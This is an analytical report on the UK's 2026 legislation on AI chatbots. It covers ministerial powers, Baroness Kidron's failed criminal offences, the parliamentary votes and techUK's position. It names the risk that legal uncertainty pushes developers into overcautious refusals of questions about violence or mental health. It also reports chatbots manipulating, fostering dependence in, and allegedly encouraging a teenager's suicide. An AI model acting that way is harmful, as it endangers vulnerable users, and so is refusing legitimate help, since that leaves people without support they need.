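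In the Department for Education's memorandum on the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, the government named AI chatbots and VPNs as services it wanted the power to regulate. The law could then deal with, for example, a companion chatbot that keeps a 13-year-old talking until 3 a.m.

Ministers could also use the child access power to give Open Rights Group much of what it asked Kendall for. Regulations may specify the steps a provider must take and refer to published technical standards, so ministers could require chatbot companies to use only age checkers that meet a set privacy standard. A separate new power covers how companies verify that a child is old enough to consent to the use of their data. It lets ministers impose requirements on any person they specify, which seems broad enough to include age-checking companies. But the law does not require ministers to protect privacy in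 either way.

### How the child access power changed before it became law

Some of the strongest criticism concerned an earlier draft. In March, Open Rights Group warned in *MPs give ministers powers to restrict entire Internet* that ministers would not have to demonstrate any harm to children. It said a future Reform UK government could, for example, force people to show identification before seeing LGBT content. In a debate on 25 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), the crossbench peer Lord Carter of Haslemere similarly thought a minister could restrict a service because of its political bias or because people expressed gender-critical views there.

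The critics had read the draft correctly. The March text of UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* stated no purpose for the power. In April the government added wording about protecting children from a risk of harm. The minister Olivia Bailey then told MPs that ministers could use the power only for that purpose, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief.

The change gives a company or a user grounds to challenge a minister in court for restricting a service for some other reason. It does not require the minister to prove that the service has harmed anyone. A minister who sincerely believed that material about gender identity harms children might still be able to restrict it, so Open Rights Group's example is less likely under the final law but still possible.

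In the final Act, the government also agreed to report on progress within three months, instead of the six it proposed in its April draft. It turned a power that ministers *may* use into one that they *must* use, although they still decide what is appropriate. It did not accept a Lords proposal that would have ended, after two years, ministers' ability to use the power to amend other Acts, so future governments will inherit the power in full.

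### What lawyers and academics thought of the powers

Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, published his first comments on 3 March, the day after ministers tabled the illegal AI content power. In *Round 2* (2026), he accepted that such powers are not necessarily wrong when technology changes quickly. But he thought this one had too few safeguards, and asked whether Parliament would have the time and independent information to judge regulations before voting on them. Ofcom could supply that information, but Hall doubted it would, because it sees its job as carrying out the law, not advising on reform.

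The enacted text only partly addresses his objection. Under the child access power, Ofcom must provide research or advice if ministers ask for it, and then publish the advice. But ministers do not have to ask, and the illegal AI content power has no such arrangement.

Hall also noticed that the power over AI content was wide enough to let ministers create new criminal offences, and suggested an amendment to prevent this. The final Act contains no such exclusion. A day later, in *Another Software Update to Online Safety* (2026), he discussed the child access power, which the government had added at the very end of the bill's passage. He said ministers were "legislating at speed" so that they could legislate at speed in future. He was unsure whether they had meant the power to cover every internet service. The Department for Education's memorandum shows that they meant it to go beyond the services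 the Act already regulates.

In April, Yan (2026) interviewed several specialists for *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, and they were divided. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University and legal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, said the changes amounted to introducing about a third of the Act again. She was concerned about the breadth of the powers but did not object to amending one Act through another, which is normal.

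Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, thought Parliament's supervision would be "extremely limited". She also said the approach was not dramatically new, because the Online Safety Act already allowed ministers to add offences by regulation. The government's memorandum cited similar precedents. For example, the Act already lets ministers make regulations covering app stores, and amend parts of the Act to do so.

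Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University who studies online sexual abuse, defended the powers most strongly. She said Parliament should never grant them lightly, but that threats were emerging at extraordinary speed. She added that the amendments "aren't necessarily a blank cheque" because they were tied to specific harms.

In the debate of 18 March, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said the AI content power would be "a dangerous blank cheque" unless ministers gave four binding assurances (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron also thought the power had too little substance.

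Martellozzo's description fits the AI content power fairly well, because the law already defines which content is illegal. It fits the child access power less well, because "a risk of harm" to children could cover many things and the minister decides which services to restrict.

Woods raised another objection, which matters more for chatbots. Rules made under the Crime and Policing Act have to concern illegal activity, but chatbots also cause mental health problems and addiction, so Woods called the result "a partial solution". Ministers can fill some of the gap by using the child access power to keep children away from a chatbot or certain features, but the gap remains for adults. Neither power lets ministers regulate a chatbot that encourages a lonely 40-year-old man to depend on it without telling him anything illegal.

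Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK, a former policy director of Open Rights Group, called the changes a "desperate" attempt to get ahead. He already thought the Act resembled Frankenstein, with pieces bolted on over the years, and expected rushed legislation to leave loopholes that companies would exploit. Like Rei-Anderson, the technology lawyer Lauro Fava thought that rules designed for older kinds of service did not suit chatbots. He said in February, in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would add to an Act that was already very complex.

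Fava agreed that Parliament needs to legislate faster, but he wanted laws that state the results companies must achieve and leave the method to them. He argued that Parliament can pass such laws sooner and that technology does not overtake them as easily. The Molly Rose Foundation's proposed duty of care follows similar reasoning, although the foundation wants it for the sake of children, while Fava mainly wanted workable rules for companies.

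Owen Bennett, formerly Ofcom's head of international online safety, was more worried about trust. He said the Act had survived much controversy partly because governments could say it had public backing, which would be harder to argue once "the minister of the day" can amend it. Others told Yan that companies might find the new rules easier to challenge, and that lobbying a few ministers might be easier than lobbying hundreds of MPs.

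### The government's case for speed and the promised vote

The UK government's main argument was that online services change faster than Parliament can pass bills. In its memorandum of 2 March, it said it wanted to act once it had consulted and gathered evidence, "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". It could not put detailed duties into the Crime and Policing Bill because it did not yet know which ones would work. It also thought the power was "appropriately constrained and predictable", because new duties would resemble existing ones.

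That is a reasonable argument for leaving technical details to regulations, but a less convincing one for letting ministers amend nearly any part of the Online Safety Act, since they had already decided that every chatbot provider should have illegal content duties. Parliament could have written those duties into the bill and left the details until later. Lord Carter preferred this approach to the restrictions on children. He also quoted the government's own Attorney General, who said in 2024 that excessive use of such powers "upsets the proper balance between Parliament and the executive".

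Ministers replied that Parliament would have a vote. Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records that Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, repeated this promise to peers on 25 March, after Narayan had made it to MPs in February. The draft already required a vote, so the promise was not a concession.

Open Rights Group had questioned the value of such a vote in February. Regulations take the form of statutory instruments (SIs), and the group quoted the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, as saying that "no SI has been rejected by the House of Commons since 1979". The group concluded that the powers would "virtually remove parliamentary scrutiny".

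The figure is good evidence that MPs will not vote down regulations on chatbots, but weaker evidence that they will have no influence, because governments with a majority seldom lose votes on bills either, and ministers can withdraw a draft they expect to lose. It also leaves out the Lords, who must approve such regulations too and have, on rare occasions, refused. Even so, ministers have little reason to compromise once they have laid a draft, because the government has not lost such a vote in the Commons in over 45 years.

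Parliament can amend a bill, and the child access power shows how much that can matter. Between March and the end of April, while the two Houses disagreed over the text, the government limited the power to protecting children from harm, promised to use it and set itself a deadline. If the March draft had been regulations, Parliament could only have accepted it as written or rejected it.

Parliament may also have little information about the regulations when it votes on them. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the Lords committee that examines regulations, told peers on 18 March that the quality of much of this legislation was "lamentable". He said departments very often failed to provide an impact assessment or a useful explanation, and that none of the recent regulations under the Online Safety Act had been particularly impressive.

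Lord Clement-Jones had asked for an equivalent of the "super-affirmative" procedure, in which Parliament can comment on a draft before ministers settle the final version. The government kept the ordinary procedure but offered some of the same benefits informally. Bailey promised to show draft regulations to the relevant select committees and opposition spokespeople before laying them. Baroness Kidron thanked a minister in the Lords on 16 April for offering to bring the AI regulations to the House, its committees and her personally, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). If ministers keep these promises, MPs and peers will be able to ask for changes while changes are still possible, but neither Act requires ministers to keep them.

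The argument that there was no time to put the duties in a bill gets weaker the longer ministers wait to use the illegal AI content power.

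## The attempt in Parliament to make unsafe chatbots a crime

Child-safety groups had only a press release to judge the February plan by when they welcomed it. Ministers published their legal text on 2 March, and eight days later a coalition coordinated by the Online Safety Act Network urged Parliament to reject the government's approach. The coalition backed a stricter alternative from the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, which would make it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. According to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026), the signatories objected that the government was ignoring systemic harms beyond illegal content.

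This was broadly consistent with 5Rights' position in February, when it welcomed the promise but also said that protection must go beyond illegal content. The text of 2 March dealt only with illegal content, set no deadline and left ministers to decide whether to act.

Counts of the campaign's backers differ. MLex put the number at 31 on 10 March, including both individuals and organisations. On 18 March, according to Parallel Parliament's record, Kidron told the Lords that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments and that she believed they had written to every peer. A figure of 44 has also circulated, but its origin is unclear. Most likely more groups joined during those eight days, though Kidron may have been counting the signatures on a separate letter. Her figure of 45 is the best available for support at the time of the vote, but it is her own count as the amendments' sponsor.

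### Kidron's earlier attempts

Kidron began with more modest proposals. By November 2025 the Children's Commissioner was supporting an amendment of hers that would have brought generative AI services under Ofcom's codes on illegal content and the protection of children. AI companies would then have had to meet the same standards as other online platforms.

On 2 March, the day ministers tabled their own power, Kidron asked the Lords to vote on an amendment requiring online services, including providers of large language models, to assess the risk of people using them to create child sexual abuse images. A company already regulated by the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to tell Ofcom about any risk it found. Peers rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, and UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists only 11 Conservatives in favour.

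She returned 16 days later with much tougher amendments and won. Her co-sponsors were Lord Stevenson of Labour, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, the crossbencher Viscount Colville and Baroness Morgan, a former Conservative cabinet minister.

### What would have become a crime

UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* prints the amendments' six new clauses in full. The clauses defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system that can produce text, images and other content, and is designed to respond like a human or hold humanlike conversations. This definition covered the private chatbots that the Online Safety Act had missed.

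One clause would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that promotes terrorism or real-world violence, or helps a user choose tactics or targets. It would also have covered chatbots that produce content threatening national security or encourage activity threatening public safety. A company would also have committed an offence by releasing a chatbot without assessing these risks, or by finding a risk and doing nothing about it before release.

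Another clause covered all illegal content and, for users under 18, some things that are legal. These included any content the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, chatbots that might mislead a child into thinking they were human, and designs that coercively prolong a conversation. A company could have been prosecuted, for example, if its companion chatbot coercively kept a 13-year-old talking late into the night.

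Under this second clause, a provider whose chatbot produced such content would also have committed an offence if it had not assessed the risks properly or had not reduced them effectively. The assessment had to include product testing and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For a companion chatbot, the provider also had to consider addictive design, emotional manipulation and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them). The amendments treated any chatbot that people can use for companionship as a companion chatbot, so these rules would probably have applied to ChatGPT as well as Replika.

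Kidron's text would have required chatbots to refer questions about suicide to Samaritans or another qualified service, questions about health to the NHS website, and reports of child abuse to Childline. It would also have required providers to publish annual reports on their compliance.

They would also have needed highly effective age assurance for any chatbot that could produce "primary priority content", the Act's term for pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Many general-purpose chatbots can probably produce some of this if a user tries hard enough. Kidron's amendments could therefore have led to the widespread age checks on adults that Open Rights Group feared, even though she and the group both objected to the breadth of the government's power.

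The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine, or both. Directors and managers who consented to or connived at an offence would have been personally guilty.

For the main offences, prosecutors would not have had to prove that a company intended its chatbot to produce the content or knew that it would. Users can get many language models to produce something illegal, so most providers would have had to rely on the defences. A company could have avoided conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report content. Another defence would have covered people testing a product's safety. In practice, the law would have worked much like a duty to assess and reduce risks, with prison as the most severe penalty.

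The drafting needed work. One paragraph on companion chatbots required the provider to ensure that the chatbot's language suggested an exclusive relationship with the user, the opposite of what Kidron must have meant. Another listed content "detrimental to equality of treatment", a phrase that would be hard to apply in a criminal trial. Kidron told peers she was willing to spend the next few weeks improving the text with both sides of the House.

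### How the two schemes compared

The government's rival text was amendment 429B, the illegal AI content power that let ministers extend the Online Safety Act by regulations.

| | Kidron's amendments | Government amendment 429B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI systems designed to converse or respond like a human | Any internet service that can generate AI content, unless ministers narrow this |
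| Legal but harmful content | Included for users under 18, along with manipulative design | Not included |
| Enforcement | Criminal prosecution, with court orders against some services | Ofcom's existing powers, once ministers make regulations |
| Redress for families | A right to ask a court to order the provider to act | None |
| Timing | Offences written into the bill | No deadline |

The government's text had the broader wording of the two, but Kidron did not trust it. She said officials had told her they intended to narrow its scope in the regulations and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She described the amendment as "limitless in wording but uncertain in application".

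It left out legal content partly because ministers planned to deal with legal harms to children separately, after their consultation. Kidron's supporters could reply that in March this was still only a plan.

Kidron complained that parents had nowhere to seek redress. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and she said the police do not regard a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue. She wanted to create a new right not to suffer serious harm from the content covered by her proposed offences. A court could order a provider to take particular steps if it found that the provider's chatbot had infringed this right or was about to.

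This would have helped a family with a child in danger, if they could afford to go to court. It would have done less for bereaved parents, who would have had to hope for a prosecution because the right belonged to the person harmed and the clause did not mention compensation.

Kidron's scheme also had an enforcement gap. One clause let Ofcom ask a court to restrict payments to a service or block it, and told the regulator to consider acting quickly if lives were at risk. But the clause applied only to companies that already provided a service regulated by the Online Safety Act. Ofcom could not have used it to get a purely private chatbot blocked, although prosecutors could have pursued the chatbot's maker.

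### The debate of 18 March

Megan Garcia and her husband came to Parliament on 5 March to talk about their son, Sewell Setzer, an American teenager who killed himself after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. Kidron told the Lords that members of both Houses had been moved by the story of a boy whom the chatbot had "coerced, bullied and, finally, encouraged to commit suicide". She said that his death had led Character.AI to restrict its chatbot to adults, but that many other chatbots remained open to children.

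The case helps explain why campaigners found the government's text too narrow. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, so illegal content duties might have applied to the last messages Kidron described, but probably not to the emotional attachment that came before them.

Some of Kidron's other evidence was weaker. She read out a Reddit post in which a parent said that Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, had interrupted a little girl's story to ask what she was wearing. An anonymous post cannot establish that this happened or how common such incidents are, and Kidron said Amazon had not yet launched the product in the UK. She also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which chatbots helped to plan attacks.

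Her supporters came from most parts of the House. Church in Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reports that the Bishop of Oxford warned of a "tsunami of harm" and said the pursuit of profit was driving the development of chatbots. The Conservative Baroness Harding dismissed the idea of waiting for a general AI bill, which she thought would take a very long time to arrive (Parallel Parliament). Clement-Jones promised the Liberal Democrats' "very strong support" and described the harm as engineered (Parallel Parliament).

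Stevenson was more generous to the government. He congratulated the minister on listening to peers and said the amendment was as close as he had seen ministers come to fixing the problem. But in his speech, published by Parallel Parliament, he said it did not go far enough.

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said the government shared the House's wish to stop illegal chatbots but asked for "breathing space" to consult so that the regulations would work. He reminded peers that they could reject those regulations, so Kidron had exaggerated when she said Parliament would have no oversight of them. Her stronger argument was that ministers were offering another consultation when children were already using the products.

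Kidron also told peers that enforcement of the Online Safety Act had so far produced a single civil fine, of £55,000. Ofcom had in fact reported six fines by mid-January, two months before the debate. Kidron may have been thinking of the fine against the AI nudification site, the case closest to her subject. The correct figure weakens her argument only slightly, since six is still a small number when Ofcom had by then investigated more than 90 platforms. But some of those investigations were still open, so the low number of fines does not prove that Ofcom was failing to enforce the law.

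### The Lords approve both schemes

Kidron won by 203 votes to 148. According to UK Parliament's record, 79 Conservatives, 46 Liberal Democrats, 45 crossbenchers and nine bishops, including the Archbishop of Canterbury, voted with her. Three Labour peers (Stevenson, Lord Mitchell and Lord Wills) defied their government to do the same. Her opponents were 142 Labour peers, two Conservatives, one crossbencher and three peers with no party or group.

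Peers formally voted only on the first of the six clauses, which covered terrorism and national security, but they added all six to the bill. The speeches had been mostly about children, and Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing*, reported the result as approval of the whole scheme.

Later that day the Lords also approved the government's power by 83 votes to 64, with far fewer peers taking part than in the first vote. The bill now contained both schemes, although Kidron had described the choice between them as "a binary". According to UK Parliament, 81 Labour peers and two who belonged to no party voted in favour, while those against included 37 Conservatives, 13 Liberal Democrats and 11 crossbenchers.

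Not everyone who opposed the government's power supported Kidron's offences. Of the 37 Conservatives who voted against the power, 18 had voted for Kidron's amendment, two had voted against it and 17 had not voted on it. Lord Young of Acton, the founder of the Free Speech Union, was one of the two who opposed both. A civil libertarian could object to both schemes, but the voting lists do not record reasons.

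### Why ministers preferred regulation

The bill returned to the Commons on 14 April with 532 Lords amendments, 27 of which the government had opposed, according to the House of Commons Library. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said regulation was a more effective and proportionate way to deal with chatbots than the criminal law. Hanson expanded on this argument in the Lords two days later, in a speech published by Westminster Brief. He said the offences would leave companies unsure how to comply, catch people acting in good faith, and duplicate the existing system.

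The concern about uncertainty was reasonable. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom publishes codes that set out how a company can meet its duties, and it can fine a company without a trial. Kidron's text listed many precautions, but a developer would still not have known whether a jury would consider its steps reasonable. Some developers might have made their chatbots refuse any question about violence or mental health, including a student's question about the history of terrorism or a teenager's request for help.

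Both ministers also argued that regulation would work better against foreign companies. Hanson went further and said the offences would not apply overseas. Kidron's clauses did not expressly extend to conduct abroad. Prosecutors could perhaps have argued that a company commits the offence in Britain by making a chatbot available there, but they would have struggled to bring a Californian executive to court. Ofcom, however, can ask a court to cut off a service in the UK without anyone being arrested.

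But the government was using criminal law against technology companies elsewhere in the same bill. It was creating an offence of making or supplying nudification tools. It also backed criminal liability for senior executives whose companies defy Ofcom's decisions on removing intimate images (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

These offences show that ministers did not object in principle to prosecuting technology companies, including foreign ones. Ministers could defend the distinction on the grounds that a nudification tool exists to do something harmful, while a general chatbot has many lawful uses, and that an executive whose company defies an Ofcom decision has already been told what the company must do. But they could have offered Kidron a similar compromise, in which a chatbot provider committed a crime only by disobeying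 Ofcom.

Jones also argued that Kidron's definition was too narrow, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). She said it would miss AI toys such as Gabbo, and image generators that produce sexual pictures of women without their consent. She was probably right about image generators that do not converse. The toys are a less convincing example, because a toy that chats with a child does seem to "engage in conversations" like a human. A toy might still fall outside the definition if a court decided that a chatbot must be able to produce images as well as text.

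### MPs reject the offences

Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative, asked Jones why the government would not support Kidron. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, she wanted safety by design, so that companies could not bring harmful AI products to market. In a further intervention, an MP, apparently Dinenage again, compared chatbots to aircraft, whose designers do not wait for a crash before thinking about safety.

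Jones agreed that companies should design out addictive and manipulative features, and said the difficulty was how to achieve this. She did not explain how a power limited to illegal content would do so.

A Labour member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted that the government would reject the ban but asked for action on chatbots by the end of the year. She said enforcement was slow or non-existent even where the Online Safety Act already applied. Jones promised to work with the technology department to do what they could as quickly as possible.

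MPs then rejected all six chatbot clauses without a division (a recorded vote of MPs). They did hold divisions on several other Lords amendments, including those on youth diversion orders, the glorification of terrorism and Iran. The government's power over AI content passed by 247 to 21 in a single vote on hundreds of amendments, according to Parallel Parliament. An MP might have voted against the whole group because they opposed a different amendment in it, so the 21 votes are very weak evidence of opposition to the power.

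MPs replaced the offences with an amendment requiring the government to report to Parliament on its progress towards regulations. Jones told MPs that this amendment would capture the image generators and toys that Kidron's would miss. But it required only a report, so those products could be covered only under the separate power.

### The Lords give way

On 16 April, Hanson asked peers to accept the reporting duty. To make the offer more attractive, he also promised to share draft regulations with Kidron and others in advance.

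Kidron had met Hanson and the technology minister Kanishka Narayan the previous evening. She thanked them but was disappointed that they had agreed to see her only after tabling their amendment. In her account, published by Parallel Parliament, she had repeatedly raised the grooming of children by chatbots and had "been met with process, not action". She said that sharing the draft regulations would not help if they contained nothing on enforcement or redress.

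Clement-Jones said the progress report would "protect absolutely no one today" and regretted that the government had abandoned the personal liability of senior managers. Hanson replied that the two sides shared an objective, which he described as tackling illegal AI-generated content, and disagreed only about the most effective way to reach it. That was not quite accurate, because Kidron's supporters were at least as worried about manipulation that is legal.

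To save time, her other supporters chose not to speak. She then asked the House to insist on its amendments, which would have sent them back to the Commons, and lost by 115 votes to 121. UK Parliament lists 46 Conservatives, 37 Liberal Democrats and 23 crossbenchers on her side, along with the Bishop of Southwark, Lord Mitchell of Labour and seven others. Her opponents were 117 Labour peers, two crossbenchers and two peers who belonged to no party.

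The proposed offences had now failed. The Commons and the Lords kept sending the bill back and forth until 27 April, but the last Commons vote, listed in UK Parliament's *Find House of Commons votes* (2026), was about the dispute over Iran. The bill became law on 29 April.

The final Act therefore contains the government's power and requires ministers to report on it by the end of 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations by then. The requirement sets no standard for progress, so a minister could comply by reporting that very little had been made. The campaign still secured a deadline, which the government's original text did not include.

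### What the votes reveal about the parties

| Date and House | Question | Result | Parties in favour | Parties against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March, Lords | Add the first of Kidron's offences | Passed, 203–148 | 79 Conservative, 46 Liberal Democrat, 3 Labour | 142 Labour, 2 Conservative |
| 18 March, Lords | Add the government's power | Passed, 83–64 | 81 Labour | 37 Conservative, 13 Liberal Democrat |
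| 14 April, Commons | Reject Kidron's offences | Agreed without a division | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 16 April, Lords | Insist on Kidron's offences | Defeated, 115–121 | 46 Conservative, 37 Liberal Democrat, 1 Labour | 117 Labour |

The totals also include crossbenchers, bishops, members of smaller parties and unaffiliated peers. Both Green peers who voted on 18 March supported Kidron, as did five from the Democratic Unionist Party, three Ulster Unionists and one from Plaid Cymru. The SNP could not vote on the offences because it takes no seats in the Lords and MPs held no division on them.

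In February, the main Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople attacked the plan without mentioning chatbots. These votes reveal more about the parties' positions on chatbots, because members who vote must accept or reject a particular text, and Parliament publishes their names. By April, there was good evidence that Liberal Democrat peers wanted stricter rules for chatbots than the government did. Their spokesman had committed the party to Kidron's amendments, and none of its peers voted against them.

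The Conservative position is harder to establish. Kidron said she believed the party was allowing a free vote on 18 March, meaning its managers did not tell peers how to vote. If so, the 79 votes are a good guide to what those peers thought but do not amount to party policy. Lord Davies of Gower, who led for the Conservatives on the bill, did not vote on Kidron's amendment that day or in April. He voted against the government's power, and two Conservatives were tellers (vote counters) for that side. The front bench seems to have been more comfortable opposing the power than supporting new criminal offences.

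The April vote suggests the same thing. Just before it, 124 Conservatives had voted for a review of whether to ban Iranian state organisations, according to UK Parliament. No more than 46 of them can have stayed to support Kidron, so at least 78 abstained or left. Seven more votes from that group could have given her a majority. No Conservative voted against her. Some may have doubted the offences, while others may have thought the Lords had made its point or gone home because it was Thursday evening.

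Party discipline also affects Labour's voting figures. Hanson urged his colleagues to vote against Kidron, and nearly all those present did. Some of them may have shared Stevenson's view that the government's text was too weak. Stevenson, who had sponsored and voted for the offences in March, did not vote in April.

Even a clear vote is hard to interpret because the two Houses bargain with each other. Peers often insist on an amendment to get a better offer, knowing that MPs can reject it again. Kidron asked for support on those terms. In March she asked peers to tell the government to return with something narrower and enforceable. In April she said that sending the amendments back was her only way to make ministers work with her. A peer could therefore have voted with her both times without wanting a developer to face five years in prison.

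## What chatbot companies and their trade body said and did

Chatbot developers said very little in public while peers debated whether to threaten them with prison. Their trade association, techUK, published a detailed position in May 2026, after Parliament had passed both laws. The companies also changed their products, but the best-known changes came before the February plan.

### What the companies said about the February plan

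None of the main providers (OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Character.AI and Replika) appears to have made a public statement about the plan. The Guardian approached OpenAI and xAI for comment, and there is no sign that either has answered. A CNN report, republished by GhanaWeb as *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (2026), named ChatGPT and Grok among the services facing a crackdown, and City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act* added Gemini. Neither article included a response from the companies.

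This silence is not evidence of consent or opposition. The government had not yet published a legal text, and City AM reported that chatbots would face the same duties as social media platforms, which was more than ministers had promised. Company lawyers would have had good reason to wait for the amendment. Some companies may also have preferred to talk to officials in private.

Most of the chatbot companies responded to the government's consultation. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026), which the technology department published in June, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, X and xAI as respondents, but not Character.AI or Replika. The list doesn't show whether any of them wrote about chatbots, or what they said. People who used the full questionnaire could choose which chapters to answer, so Google, for example, might have dealt only with YouTube. The department summarised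 the industry's views without saying which company held them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind also sent representatives to a House of Commons committee on 13 October 2026. According to a Wired report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic urged British lawmakers to regulate AI. The hearing opened an inquiry into AI security, and UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) mentions safety testing, incident reporting and former employees' warnings of catastrophic risks. The companies' call for regulation does not show that they support the chatbot duties, because a company can want rules on those subjects and still oppose an age limit for its chatbot.

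### techUK's position of May 2026

techUK represents over 1,100 technology companies, most of them small or medium-sized. On 14 May, twelve days before the consultation closed, it set out its views in a policy paper, techUK's *Children Online* (2026), and a press release, techUK's *Blanket social media bans will push children to less moderated platforms* (2026). Ministers had held their new powers for two weeks, so techUK was trying to influence how they would use them.

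The paper said concerns about chatbots were real, including the risk that children become emotionally dependent on services designed to feel like relationships. It called extending Online Safety Act duties to chatbots the Act does not cover "in principle, reasonable". But techUK wanted ministers to apply new AI obligations only to companion services, and to exclude AI features embedded in other products. It feared that treating companion chatbots and tutoring tools alike would burden the tutoring tools while leaving too little attention for companion chatbots.

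techUK gave up little by agreeing "in principle", because Parliament had already given ministers the power to extend the duties. Still, the industry's main trade body was not defending the gap in the Act. Individual companies may have disagreed, since a trade association's position is usually a compromise among its members.

techUK suggested three questions for deciding which services the new obligations should cover:

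- Does the service encourage strong emotional attachment?
- Does it personalise its responses in ways that deepen dependence?
- Do children use it in a context where they are already vulnerable?

techUK also wanted Ofcom to supervise companies through risk assessments of each service, and argued against banning particular features for children. It reasoned that the same feature can be harmless on one service and dangerous on another, depending on the default settings, the moderation and how the company makes money. For instance, a livestream on a carefully moderated children's platform carries less risk than one on a network that spends almost nothing on safety. techUK thought a ban would disrupt responsible companies while leaving the incentives of irresponsible ones mostly unchanged.

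This is a good argument against a crude ban, but techUK was arguing against bans "imposed in primary legislation", meaning Acts of Parliament. Regulations under the child access power could, in theory, distinguish between the two livestreams, which techUK thought a ban would fail to do. They might not do so well, though, and Ofcom probably knows more about individual services than ministers do.

techUK did not oppose all hard rules. It supported stricter requirements for direct messages from strangers and live image-sharing, where it thought the evidence of harm was concrete and some platforms had "simply declined to act". It also found the case for regulating business models more persuasive than the case for regulating features, and said a platform designed to keep children online for very long periods warranted "some kind of intervention". The same reasoning would seem to apply to some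 companion chatbots.

On age checks, techUK was closer to the civil-liberties organisations than to the charities. It said companies should ask for identity documents only where the risk justified it, as with explicit content, and pointed out that telling a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old is much harder than telling a child from an adult. It also cited early figures from Australia's regulator showing that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had access to social media after the country's ban. But it accepted age assurance as a legitimate tool and wanted a national system that would let people prove their age once instead of separately to every service.

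### A tutoring tool and a chatbot used as a friend

techUK drew its line between companion services and embedded features slightly differently in the two documents. In the policy paper, it asked ministers to limit new obligations to companion services. In the press release, it asked for a distinction between "standalone conversational AI services" and AI features within other products. ChatGPT is a standalone conversational service, but OpenAI does not sell it as a companion, so ChatGPT could fall on either side of the line depending on which document ministers followed.

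An AI tutor built into a school's learning platform falls outside the present Act, under the test Ofcom has published, if it talks to one pupil at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. techUK would leave such a tutor outside the new rules too. It pointed to the Department for Education's product safety standards for AI tutoring tools as a model. Those standards rule out manipulative design and making the software seem human, and require strong safeguarding procedures. A tutor that met them would be unlikely to become a child's closest confidant, so exempting it from rules on emotional dependence seems sensible.

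The exemption makes less sense for illegal content. An abuse image is equally illegal whether a tutoring tool or a companion chatbot produces it. A well-designed tutor may pose very little risk, but that is a reason for light duties rather than an exemption, and a risk assessment, techUK's own preferred method, would show how low the risk was. techUK did not say whether its companions-only rule was meant to apply to illegal content duties as well as to new rules on emotional dependence.

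A child can make a general chatbot her companion without any change to the product, as when a lonely 12-year-old who uses one for homework starts telling it about her day. The *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) from Internet Matters, whose research on chatbot use techUK cited, suggests that a number of children do this. Among vulnerable children who used chatbots, 16% said they did so because they wanted a friend.

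The new obligations probably wouldn't apply to the chatbot under the policy paper, because it isn't a companion service, but they probably would under the press release. techUK's three questions also suggest that it should be covered, since the girl is already vulnerable and a chatbot that remembers what she told it the day before may deepen her dependence.

| Service | Policy paper (companion services only) | Press release (standalone conversational services) | techUK's three questions |
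|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor inside a school platform | Outside | Outside | Probably outside, if it meets the school standards |
| General chatbot that a lonely child treats as a friend | Probably outside | Probably inside | Probably inside |
| Grok as a feature of X | Outside | Outside | Depends on how Grok behaves and how children use it |

Grok is an awkward case for techUK, because Grok on X prompted the February plan. If ministers excluded embedded features from the illegal content duties, X would still have its existing duties for any picture that users share. But a picture that Grok made for a user who never posted it would probably stay outside the Act.

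techUK objects to regulating services by their labels but then proposes two labels of its own, "companion" and "embedded". Its three questions are a better test because they concern what a service does and who uses it. Kidron had gone to the other extreme by counting any chatbot that people can use for companionship, which would have covered the 12-year-old's chatbot and very likely the tutor too.

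In June, ministers did not adopt techUK's position. According to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), Liz Kendall said that under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and that other AI chat apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities".

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has published more than the other providers about how it treats children. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died by suicide at 16, sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the next month, and the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* praised OpenAI's announcements "despite the circumstances", because the company openly discussed the conflict between teenagers' safety and their privacy and freedom, and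 promised to put safety first.

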